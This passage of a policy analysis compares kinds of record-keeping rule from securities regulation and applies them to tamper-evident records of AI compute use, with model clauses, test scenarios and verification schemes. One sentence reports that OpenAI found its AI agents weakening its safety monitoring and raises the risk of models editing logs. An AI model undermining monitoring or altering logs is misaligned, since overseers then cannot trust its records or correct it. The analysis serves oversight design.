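The CFTC's 2017 rule is a harder test for Greenberg, because nine years later it needs no amendment. Nothing in it conflicts with cloud storage or post-quantum signatures, but it is no easier to apply than when it was written. In December 2026, a futures broker that signs its logs with a 256-bit elliptic curve cannot tell from the rule whether those logs are still "authentic and reliable", or when it must switch to another kind of signature. The CFTC has declined to endorse particular systems, and because the rule does not go out of date, the agency has no occasion to revisit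 the question.

Each scholar is therefore partly right, but about a different part of the record rules. Naming a storage technology led to a late but productive review, whereas naming an algorithm has mostly led to neglect, with worse consequences. General wording has avoided both problems, but firms get no guidance from it when the cryptography changes.

An agency could write the date of Ohm's review into the rule, so that the review would not have to wait until the rule became a nuisance. Even a two-year cycle would be too slow for a cryptographic break like HAWK's. A duty to renew protection would work faster. A firm that relies on signatures or hashes would have to protect its stored records again, using a method that is still approved, before the old one lost its approval. This would have worked smoothly for SHA-1, because firms had years of notice, but after a sudden break it would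 come too late for any firm that had relied on a single scheme.

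## Whether regulators can tell which firms comply

A duty to renew protection would help only if someone noticed when a firm ignored it. In its 2022 release, the SEC acknowledged that, under the existing write-once rule, its staff typically took records from firms' working systems and would ask for the write-once copy only if they suspected alteration. Fidelity Investments had told the SEC that this was because examiners wanted customised extracts, such as every order that one branch placed in a particular share, and write-once records were hard to search.

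### What an unopened copy is worth

The SEC's exception for suspected alteration is sensible, but it helps only when an examiner already has a reason to suspect alteration. Suppose user 417 changes customer A to customer B on a ticket in the working system, while the locked copy still names customer A. An examiner who sees only the working version sees an ordinary ticket for customer B. Unless customer A complains or a colleague reports the change, the examiner has no reason to open the locked copy, so the copy is useful mainly for confirming suspicions that arise elsewhere.

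The copy may still deter user 417, who might know that it exists. But it deters staff only if they believe somebody might look at it, and the SEC has now published the circumstances in which its examiners look.

Examiners could learn more from the locked copy by routinely comparing it with the working system. Software could match 50,000 tickets from one trading day against the locked versions in minutes and list those that differ. Many differences would be honest corrections, so examiners would need to review only those without a recorded reason.

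As firms replace write-once storage with audit trails, SEC staff are losing the option of asking for a locked copy of a record. Firms do not have to notify the SEC when they drop write-once storage, so staff may not find out that no locked copy exists until they suspect alteration and ask for one.

### The fines of December 2016

On 21 December 2016 FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, fined twelve firms a total of $14.4 million for breaking the write-once rule. Each firm had failed to keep millions of records, and in some cases hundreds of millions, in write-once format. The failures affected several systems, and most were prolonged. The largest penalties were $4 million for two Wells Fargo companies jointly, $3.5 million for two RBC companies and $2 million for RBS Securities (Rex, 2016, *Securities Regulators Fine 12 Firms over $14 million*). FINRA also found weak procedures and supervision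 at all twelve firms, and three had not kept some required records at all. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

FINRA did not report that anyone had altered a record. Reuters' *FINRA fines Wells Fargo, others $14 mln for records' changeable format* (2016) says the failures "may have allowed" alteration. The lack of reported alterations is weak evidence that the records were intact, because changes would have been hardest to see in these records.

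In these cases, FINRA had to show only that the records were in the wrong format. Even so, the cases show that large firms can break a yes-or-no rule for a long time, because someone has to check every system and a large broker has many. Until 2023 each firm had to file a representation that its chosen storage met the conditions, but that would not have shown that an order system never sent its records there. A complete list of the systems that hold required records, which the CFTC requires, would be more useful to an examiner. The SEC said in 2022 that a firm "should have documentation" of where it stores its records, but it said this while explaining what a senior executive needs to know, and did not make the list a separate condition.

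The fines were also too small, on their own, to give firms much financial reason to comply. The average fine was $1.2 million, the same amount trade associations said a large firm paid each year to run a write-once system. A large firm that went without one for two years could have saved more than the average fine. The comparison is rough, because the twelve firms probably had write-once storage for some of their records, and a fined firm also pays lawyers and must repair its systems.

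### Messages that never reached an archive

Regulators have imposed far larger penalties for messages that firms failed to keep. From October 2021, the SEC brought 95 cases with $2.3 billion in penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The firms' staff had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and other channels that the firms did not record. Finance Magnates reports a $200 million fine on JPMorgan in December 2021 and $1.1 billion in penalties on 16 firms in 2022. It puts the combined total for the SEC and the CFTC at over $2 billion, which must be well short of the true figure, since the SEC's penalties alone exceed that.

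The SEC's average penalty was about $24 million per case, 20 times FINRA's average in 2016. Different regulators set the fines, so the ratio is not a clean measure of how seriously either took the offence. It still suggests that firms risked much larger fines for losing a record than for storing it where somebody could change it.

No storage rule would have prevented these breaches, because a text from a broker's own phone never enters the firm's systems. An examiner can find the missing texts only by looking elsewhere, such as on the broker's or client's phone.

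The SEC has since turned against the campaign. One of its last rounds, $63.1 million from twelve firms, came in January 2025, in Gary Gensler's final days as chair, GRIP reported. Under his successor, Paul Atkins, the SEC has kept the old settlements in place and refused requests from several firms to match the easier terms that later firms obtained (Holland & Knight, 2025). In April 2026 the SEC described the 95 cases, together with some others, as a "misallocation" of its resources and said it was concentrating on fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust, according to Orrick (2026). FINRA did not make the same change, according to Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026).

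One of the SEC's reasons was that the cases had identified "no direct investor harm". That is a poor test for a record-keeping case, because any evidence of harm would have been in the missing messages. Its argument about resources is stronger, because fraud cases often take two years or more to develop, and staff negotiating 95 similar settlements could not work on them.

The change of policy also shows the limit of a bright-line rule, which makes a breach easy to prove but does not oblige a regulator to pursue it. Firms may not relax their compliance at once. In *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025), experts said that the campaign had improved firms' record-keeping and that firms still felt pressure to comply, although large penalties no longer seemed likely.

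### Which outcomes a regulator can measure

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that rules that set an outcome can work badly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor that outcome. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of officials and academics, contrasts factory pollution, which a chimney monitor measures directly and continuously, with nuclear accidents, which are too rare to measure. For nuclear accidents, the regulator has to rely on predictions, often from the firm's own models. One participant warned that this could lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its data so that its preferred approach looks safe.

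The SEC's test, whether a firm can recreate a record, has a definite answer for any record that an examiner picks. But the regulator wants to know whether anybody has falsified records during the past six years. Falsification is probably rare, and the people responsible try to hide it. A firm's ability to recreate a test ticket is only indirect evidence, and the 2022 rule does not require the firm or the examiner to try it.

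Firms can also exploit a test. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese's summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that cut emissions only when it recognised a laboratory test. A dishonest broker's system could similarly keep a perfect trail for any account an examiner uses, while administrators rewrite other tickets. Coglianese also describes a more ordinary danger, "teaching to the test", which involves no fraud. If examiners always try the test on order tickets, a firm may build a good trail for tickets and neglect its customer ledgers.

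Coglianese also uses medicine bottles to criticise outcome rules. US regulators required containers that children could not open, but adults struggled with them too and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The write-once rule similarly protected records in a form so awkward that examiners took them from the unprotected system instead. Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can go wrong in this way.

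Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that outcome rules suit problems that government can measure easily, and that rules naming a technology suit industries whose firms are alike and whose methods change slowly. If neither condition holds, they suggest requiring each firm to analyse its own risks, write procedures to control them and record what it does. US meat plants have worked this way since the 1990s, because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. Each plant has to identify the points where contamination can occur, set a limit for each and keep records of its checks.

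By these criteria, naming a storage technology was a poor choice for brokers, because firms range from a few people to global banks and storage has changed greatly since 1997. The criteria favour an outcome rule only if integrity is easy to measure, and it usually isn't when the firm holds all the evidence. This leaves rules that require planning and documentation, which the CFTC and the SEC both proposed and then dropped. The SEC's 2021 proposal included an "auditable system of controls", meaning a documented system that internal or external examiners could check. SIFMA objected that this nearly duplicated the audit trail, and the SEC agreed that the trail would produce the same information. The trail does show who changed a record and when, but not whether anybody has checked that the controls work.

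A planning rule would have its own weakness, because a firm that wants to falsify its records would write its own plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms are unlikely to carry out costly plans properly unless the regulator can make the firms take the public's goals seriously. Such a rule would therefore help most against careless staff and intruders. Lodging digests of the records outside the firm would make their integrity easy to measure even when the firm itself wants to falsify them, which would strengthen the argument for an outcome rule.

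### Ways of checking

Regulators and firms currently have four main ways to check a record system.

| Check | Who does it | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a storage product | A consultancy that the vendor pays | The product can meet the rule if the firm sets it up correctly |
| Outside party's promise | A company independent of the firm | Somebody outside the firm can retrieve the records |
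| Executive officer's promise | A senior manager of the firm | A named person is responsible for retrieving them |
| Sample test | An examiner | The system can recreate the records that the examiner chose |

Vendor-commissioned assessments have lost the small legal role they had, because firms no longer have to file a representation about their storage. Vendors now use the assessments mainly to reassure buyers and have little reason to publish unfavourable ones.

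The outside party has direct access to the records but seldom needs to use it, because it must download them only if the firm fails to do so. NCC Group told the SEC that this independent access gave firms an incentive to cooperate from the start. 17a-4, LLC, which provides the service, saw more value in its regular meetings with clients, which brought compliance and technology staff together to review how the firm kept its records and who had access to them. Other commenters objected that outside access exposed customer data to leaks and attacks.

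The SEC lets an executive officer, instead of a third party, promise to give regulators access to a firm's records. It first proposed requiring the officer to be able to retrieve records without relying on anyone else. SIFMA replied that no senior person in a large organisation could be expected to hold every password. Under the final rule, the officer may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists but remains responsible for what they do. In its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), the SEC estimates that either kind of promise takes a new firm one hour, which is enough time to read and sign a document but not to inspect an archive.

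An executive who promises access to the records is personally responsible and may ask awkward questions inside the firm, while an outside party that makes the promise will still be there if the firm collapses and its staff leave. But neither has to check whether anybody has changed the records. The SEC could require the outside party, which already has the access it would need, to run a few tests each quarter and send the results to the examining authority.

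A sample test is the only one of the four that examines the outcome itself. The dummy-ticket version shows that the trail works but does not show whether real records are accurate. To check those, an examiner needs evidence from outside the firm, such as customers' copies of trade confirmations. An examiner who compares 300 randomly chosen tickets with such copies has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false ticket if the firm has falsified 1 per cent of its tickets. If the firm has falsified only ten out of 50,000, the chance is about 6 per cent, so the examiner would probably miss the fraud.

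Examiners could check compliance better with data they already collect. If they kept the extract for one trading day and asked for the same day again at the next examination, software could compare every ticket in the two sets. The audit trail should explain each difference. The firm could not know in advance which day the examiner would choose. This would not catch changes the firm made before the first extract, and the regulator would have to store customer data securely for years.

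According to the SEC's 2025 filing, regulators can examine firms only periodically because of budget constraints. Testing each of the 3,298 registered broker-dealers for half a day every four years would take about 412 working days a year, roughly the time of two full-time examiners, excluding travel and preparation.

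## How each kind of rule would work for AI compute records

A regulator of compute operators would have far fewer firms to visit than the SEC, which oversees about 3,300 broker-dealers. The US Commerce Department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" were large enough to have to report under its proposal to collect reports on the largest AI projects, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). One examiner could spend half a day a year at each of 15 companies in under eight working days. But examiners need a rule to enforce, and none of the main duties that governments had adopted or proposed by December 2026 specifies how a compute operator must protect its records from alteration.

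### Duties in late 2026

| Duty | Who it covers | What it requires | Status | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Companies with very large training runs or clusters | Quarterly reports by email | Apparently abandoned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned |
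| Draft standards on AI logging | The same companies, if they choose to follow them | Details of what to log and how to store it | Not final | Not settled |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, with minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary | Not mentioned in the published commitments |

Commerce's proposal came closest to covering compute operators. A company would have had to email the department every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to a company acquiring a cluster of closely connected machines that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The department would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

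The proposal specified exactly how to count operations. For example, a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by treating them as one. But the proposal contained nothing about the records behind the count, including how long a company should keep them or how it should protect them. Commerce's questions had to cover the "integrity" of the training process, which meant defending training against sophisticated attackers.

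The emails would still have provided some of the protection of a published digest. If a company's answers gave the size of a training run, Commerce would have held a figure that the company could not alter, and any later change to that figure in the company's own records would have contradicted it. This would protect only the summary figures a company sends, and only if they were true when sent.

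The proposal rested on an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind the proposal, gave the president power to require "the keeping of such records" as well as reports. Commerce could therefore have added a storage clause, but it asked the public only how it should store the information it received.

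The EU AI Act covers a different kind of record: event logs from "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people from a distance by their faces. Its *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. For remote face recognition, the log must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Article 12 does not require the log to stay unchanged. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the article does not use the word "tamper-proof", and that a company can edit or replace ordinary application logs without anyone noticing. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the Official Journal of the EU's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024).

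Article 12 places no duty on compute operators as such. The nearest duty in the Act falls on developers of general-purpose models, who must document the computation and time used in training. They must keep that documentation up to date, which is almost the opposite of having to preserve the original.

Two standards are due to supply the technical detail. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), an international committee writes the technical specification and a European committee fits it to the Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, while the European one had only just gone out for comment. Article 12 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for the rest. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),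 cites late standards as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected. The EU's rules on electronic archives and ledgers had a similar delay.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", which does not include being able to detect changes to a record. More usefully, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, so that an authority can verify that it operated as it should. A forged log would lead to a false reconstruction, so this goal is hard to meet without some protection against forgery. The draft has a clause on "log protection" and ties retention to risk. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, a company must keep its logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. The closest the draft comes to compute records is listing changes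 in processor and bandwidth use among the events that a log may record.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the two draft standards, mentions persistent storage, secure backups, and rules on who may read, write or delete a log, but no way to show that a log has changed. Outsiders who receive logs would have to guarantee the logs' integrity, an odd emphasis because the company that keeps the logs has more reason to alter them. Neither standard is final, so the committees could still require tamper evidence.

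The White House accord is the vaguest of the four. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing at very large scale, did not sign. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

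The signatories also promised "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor would need logs of what the models accessed to check this, but the published commitments do not mention logs. OpenAI has found its AI agents weakening its safety monitoring, so an auditor would also need to know whether a model could have edited the logs.

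### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have gone further than governments, partly because many of them are thinking about treaties, under which one country would have to check another's claims. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced the network in the snapshot. Governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could assemble a large cluster in secret.

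Under this scheme an inspector does not have to trust the operator's usage records, because the chips provide a second source. But the operator has the chips in its own building, so the scheme depends on built-in software that the owner cannot change.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued that companies that rent out computing should help enforce AI rules by securing their facilities, keeping records, verifying customers and acting against those who break the rules. The companies could do this with existing equipment. They mostly already have the non-confidential information needed to estimate how much computation a job used and whether it was training a model or running a finished one. The proposal gives much less protection when a company trains models on its own chips.

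Later work has tried to get around this by adding equipment that the operator does not control. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. These include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. The researchers caution that much of the technology still needs building and testing.

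Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain a private key, which they use to prove which built-in software they are running. A chip could use a similar key to sign an hourly statement of how long it had been busy. An administrator who wanted to change a total would then need the keys of thousands of chips to forge their signatures. However, if the factory fixes the key in the hardware, the operator cannot replace the key when the signature scheme fails. The operator would have to add a second signature outside the chip or wait for the next generation of chips. A simpler log of hashed entries, with digests held outside the firm, would avoid this problem, though it would rely on whatever the operator's software recorded.

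### Four model clauses

The clauses below are invented. Each uses one of the four kinds of wording, and all require an operator to keep its compute records for six years.

| Kind of wording | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | "An operator must copy each day's compute records to write-once storage by the end of the next day and keep them there for six years." |
| Testable outcome | "For six years, an operator must be able to produce each day's compute records as first made, and to show from information outside its control that they have not changed." |
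| General standard | "An operator must keep compute records for six years in a way that ensures they remain authentic, complete and reliable." |
| Referenced technical standard | "An operator must protect compute records for six years by the methods in Standard C-20 of the National Standards Board, 2027 edition." |

Standard C-20 is also hypothetical. Suppose it requires the operator to keep a second copy of the records on certified storage, sign a digest of each day's records with a named signature scheme, and deposit the digest with an outside service. The clause cites a dated edition of the standard because US federal rules cannot automatically adopt later editions.

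The test case is an operator that trains its own models on 20,000 chips, so no customer has an invoice to compare with its records. One training run uses every chip for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (an illustrative figure), the run performs about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the reporting threshold in the Commerce proposal. Eighteen months later, an administrator moves the decimal point in the record, which now shows 1.44 million chip-hours and about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the chips' theoretical maximum were twice the sustained speed, the cluster would fall short of Commerce's separate threshold for clusters. The edit would therefore remove the only figure that made the project reportable.

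| Event | Write-once storage | Testable outcome | General standard | Standard C-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator cuts the run's chip-hours after 18 months | The lock blocks it, unless the operator's storage staff help | The change shows at the next check, and the operator must produce the original | The result depends on the controls the operator chose | The change shows at the next check |
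| A signature scheme breaks in year four | No effect, if the lock does not rely on signatures | The operator needs other proof or is in breach | No clear duty to act | The operator must go on using the broken scheme until the rule changes |
| The storage product is discontinued | The operator must find another write-once product | The operator can move the records and prove the copy is faithful | The operator can move the records as it thinks fit | The operator may have to wait for a certified replacement |
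| The operator never logs a run | No sign | No sign | No sign, but a clear breach if it comes to light | No sign, unless the standard also covers what to log |

### The altered run

Write-once storage blocks an administrator who acts alone, but it protects a compute operator's records less well than a broker's. A broker can rent the storage from a cloud company whose staff have no stake in the broker's trades. Some of the largest compute operators, such as Amazon and Google, are cloud companies themselves. If they stored their compute records in their own clouds, their own employees could defeat the storage's lock. A regulator could require these companies to use a competitor's storage, though they would probably object to giving a rival daily records of their chip use. Encrypting the records first would answer much of that objection.

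The testable clause makes the edit detectable whether the administrator acted alone or on orders, provided the operator lodged a true digest beforehand. If there is a digest for every day, a delay of eighteen months gives the forger no advantage. Standard C-20 achieves the same result by prescribing the method.

Under the general standard, an operator with good logs and an outside copy would catch the edit, but one with an ordinary database might not. The regulator could argue that the second operator's records were never "reliable", if it had a reason to look. An operator that kept its log only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would not face this question, because it could lawfully have deleted the log a year before the edit.

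### The broken signature

After the discoveries that AI companies disclosed in December, a break in year four is no longer a remote possibility. The Jerusalem Post reported that the White House repeated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but this does not assure that signatures made today will hold until 2032.

The break does not affect the write-once clause, or the testable clause if the regulator itself holds the digests. But the testable clause lets the operator choose its method, and an operator that relied on one outside service's signed timestamps could lose its proof for four years of records overnight. It would then be in breach even though it had changed nothing. That seems harsh, and a drafter might add a 90-day grace period. This would spare the operator a penalty but would not restore the evidence. Without a grace period, the risk of sudden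 breach gives operators a reason to renew their timestamps early.

Standard C-20 works worst, because the operator must use the named scheme until the regulator amends the rule, as with the DEA's list for pharmacies. Under the general standard, the operator could switch schemes immediately, or do nothing and later argue that its old signatures were reliable when it made them.

### The discontinued product

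The records would be easy to move. An operator with a million chips that wrote one 200-byte entry per chip per hour would accumulate 4.8 gigabytes a day, or about 10.5 terabytes over six years. A company of that size could copy this in a day.

Under the write-once clause, it is hard to prove that records were copied faithfully to a new product. The new product dates the files from the move, so its lock could show an examiner that nobody had altered a record since, say, June 2030, but not whether anyone had altered it before then. An operator could therefore change a record during the move without the lock revealing it. The testable clause would expose the change, because the record must still match the digests lodged in earlier years. Digests lodged under Standard C-20 would do the same, but its certification requirement adds a delay. If the laboratories had a long queue, as they have had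 for cryptographic modules, an operator might have to leave its records on a product that the maker no longer repaired.

### The run that nobody logged

None of the four clauses reveals a run that the operator never recorded, because locks and digests protect only what reaches the log. The general standard requires "complete" records, so the omission is a breach. The SEC's experience with missing text messages suggests that large penalties may follow, but only after someone finds the gap by other means.

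Compute records have an advantage here over brokers' messages because the total is known. A facility with 20,000 chips has 480,000 chip-hours available every day. A drafter could add one sentence to any of the four clauses: "The hours recorded as in use, idle and under repair must equal the number of installed chips multiplied by 24." An operator hiding the 30-day run would then have to record 14.4 million chip-hours as idle, under repair or used for other work.

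An examiner could check the idle hours against electricity use. If each busy chip and its share of the cooling draws one kilowatt (another invented figure), the run consumed 14.4 million kilowatt-hours, far more than the same chips would have used while idle. The electricity company has its own meter readings, which the operator cannot edit. Those readings would contradict the altered record, which cuts the run to 1.44 million chip-hours and so implies that 18,000 of the 20,000 chips sat idle for a month.

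The check has two weak points, the electricity readings and the count of installed chips. The readings show that chips were busy but not what they were doing, so an operator could record a secret training run as ordinary service to users. Some operators also generate their own power and so supply the readings themselves. The total is only as accurate as the chip count. Commerce's proposal would have given the government a partial count by making companies report clusters above the threshold, while Shavit's plan to track the chip supply would give a fuller one.

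The SEC's rule on electronic storage for brokers protects a record once it exists but doesn't specify which events to record. The EU's logging duty in Article 12 and the draft standards deal mostly with which events a system must record and much less with what happens to the log afterwards. A rule for compute records would need to cover both recording and protection.

### How many firms a detailed rule needs

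Three of the model clauses take much more work to write than the general standard, because someone has to decide what counts as write-once storage, what information lies outside an operator's control, or what Standard C-20 should contain. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, explains when that work is worthwhile. Officials decide what a detailed rule requires in advance, but they decide what a general standard requires only after the event, and in the meantime firms pay lawyers to predict the answer. A detailed rule therefore takes more work at first but saves work and legal fees each time it applies, so the case for one is stronger when the same question arises often.

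Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $5 million more to write than a general standard and saves each firm $50,000 in advice and argument. It would break even at 100 firms. Across 3,298 broker-dealers, it would save about $165 million, or 33 times its extra cost. Across 40 compute operators it would save $2 million, and across the 15 companies in Commerce's estimate only $750,000. On these figures, a detailed rule makes sense for broker-dealers and a general standard for compute operators.

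The result depends on how savings and costs are counted. Kaplow's argument concerns how often a law applies, and a firm may have to apply it every year. If each operator saves $50,000 a year, 40 operators would cover the extra $5 million cost of a detailed rule in two and a half years, and 15 would cover it in under seven. But a detailed rule may not last seven years. The SEC had to reinterpret its write-once rule after six, by which time 15 operators would have saved $4.5 million. The extra cost would also be lower than $5 million if drafters could borrow from existing rules. The SEC has already worked out what an audit trail must contain, and if copying from it cut the extra cost to $500,000, ten operators would cover it even if each saved $50,000 only once.

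Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend a similar starting point for the most advanced AI systems, but for different reasons. They suggest that policymakers begin with high-level principles, supervise closely how developers follow them, and quickly build up the regulator's expertise. They add that the requirements should probably become more specific over time. They reason that specific rules are easier to enforce but can go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour to require.

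Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions fit testing a new model for dangerous abilities far better than keeping compute records. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have known how to detect that a log has been altered, and chips and hours are easy to count. The assumptions hold better for entries on the kind of work, since there is no settled way to describe a job that mixes training with other uses. A regulator could follow the recommendation for those entries and still set specific rules for protecting the records.

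### A few powerful firms

Kaplow's arithmetic, as applied here, includes the cost of drafting and advice but not the harm from evasion. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can afford to dispute the meaning of "reliable" for years, against a regulator with a handful of staff who may need the company's help to understand its systems. The harm from one hidden run could also far exceed the legal fees. To use invented figures again, if one successful falsification would cause $100 million of harm, and vague wording made it 5 percentage points more likely that some operator would get away with one, the vague wording would add $5 million in expected harm. That would be enough to justify the detailed rule even if it saved firms nothing.

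The accord is an early example of vague terms applied to so few firms. Its published commitments require minimum standards without saying what they must contain, so the six companies are largely free to decide. Each company will also choose its own auditor. An auditor of technology companies argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to protect those who do the work properly from competitors who don't. An auditor who interprets an undefined standard strictly risks losing one of only six potential clients.

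On the other hand, vague wording is easier to supervise when there are few firms. A regulator with 15 operators can inspect all of them every year and tell each one in writing whether its system is good enough. The CFTC refused to give the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation this kind of answer when it asked, but a regulator with so few firms would have less reason to refuse.

Powerful firms can influence a detailed rule too, by lobbying while officials write it. Trade associations persuaded the CFTC to drop a requirement for written procedures and the SEC to drop one for keeping interim versions of records. They made their case in comment letters that anyone can read, and both agencies had to publish their reasons. Outsiders have much less to examine when a company persuades an inspector in a private meeting that its records are "reliable".
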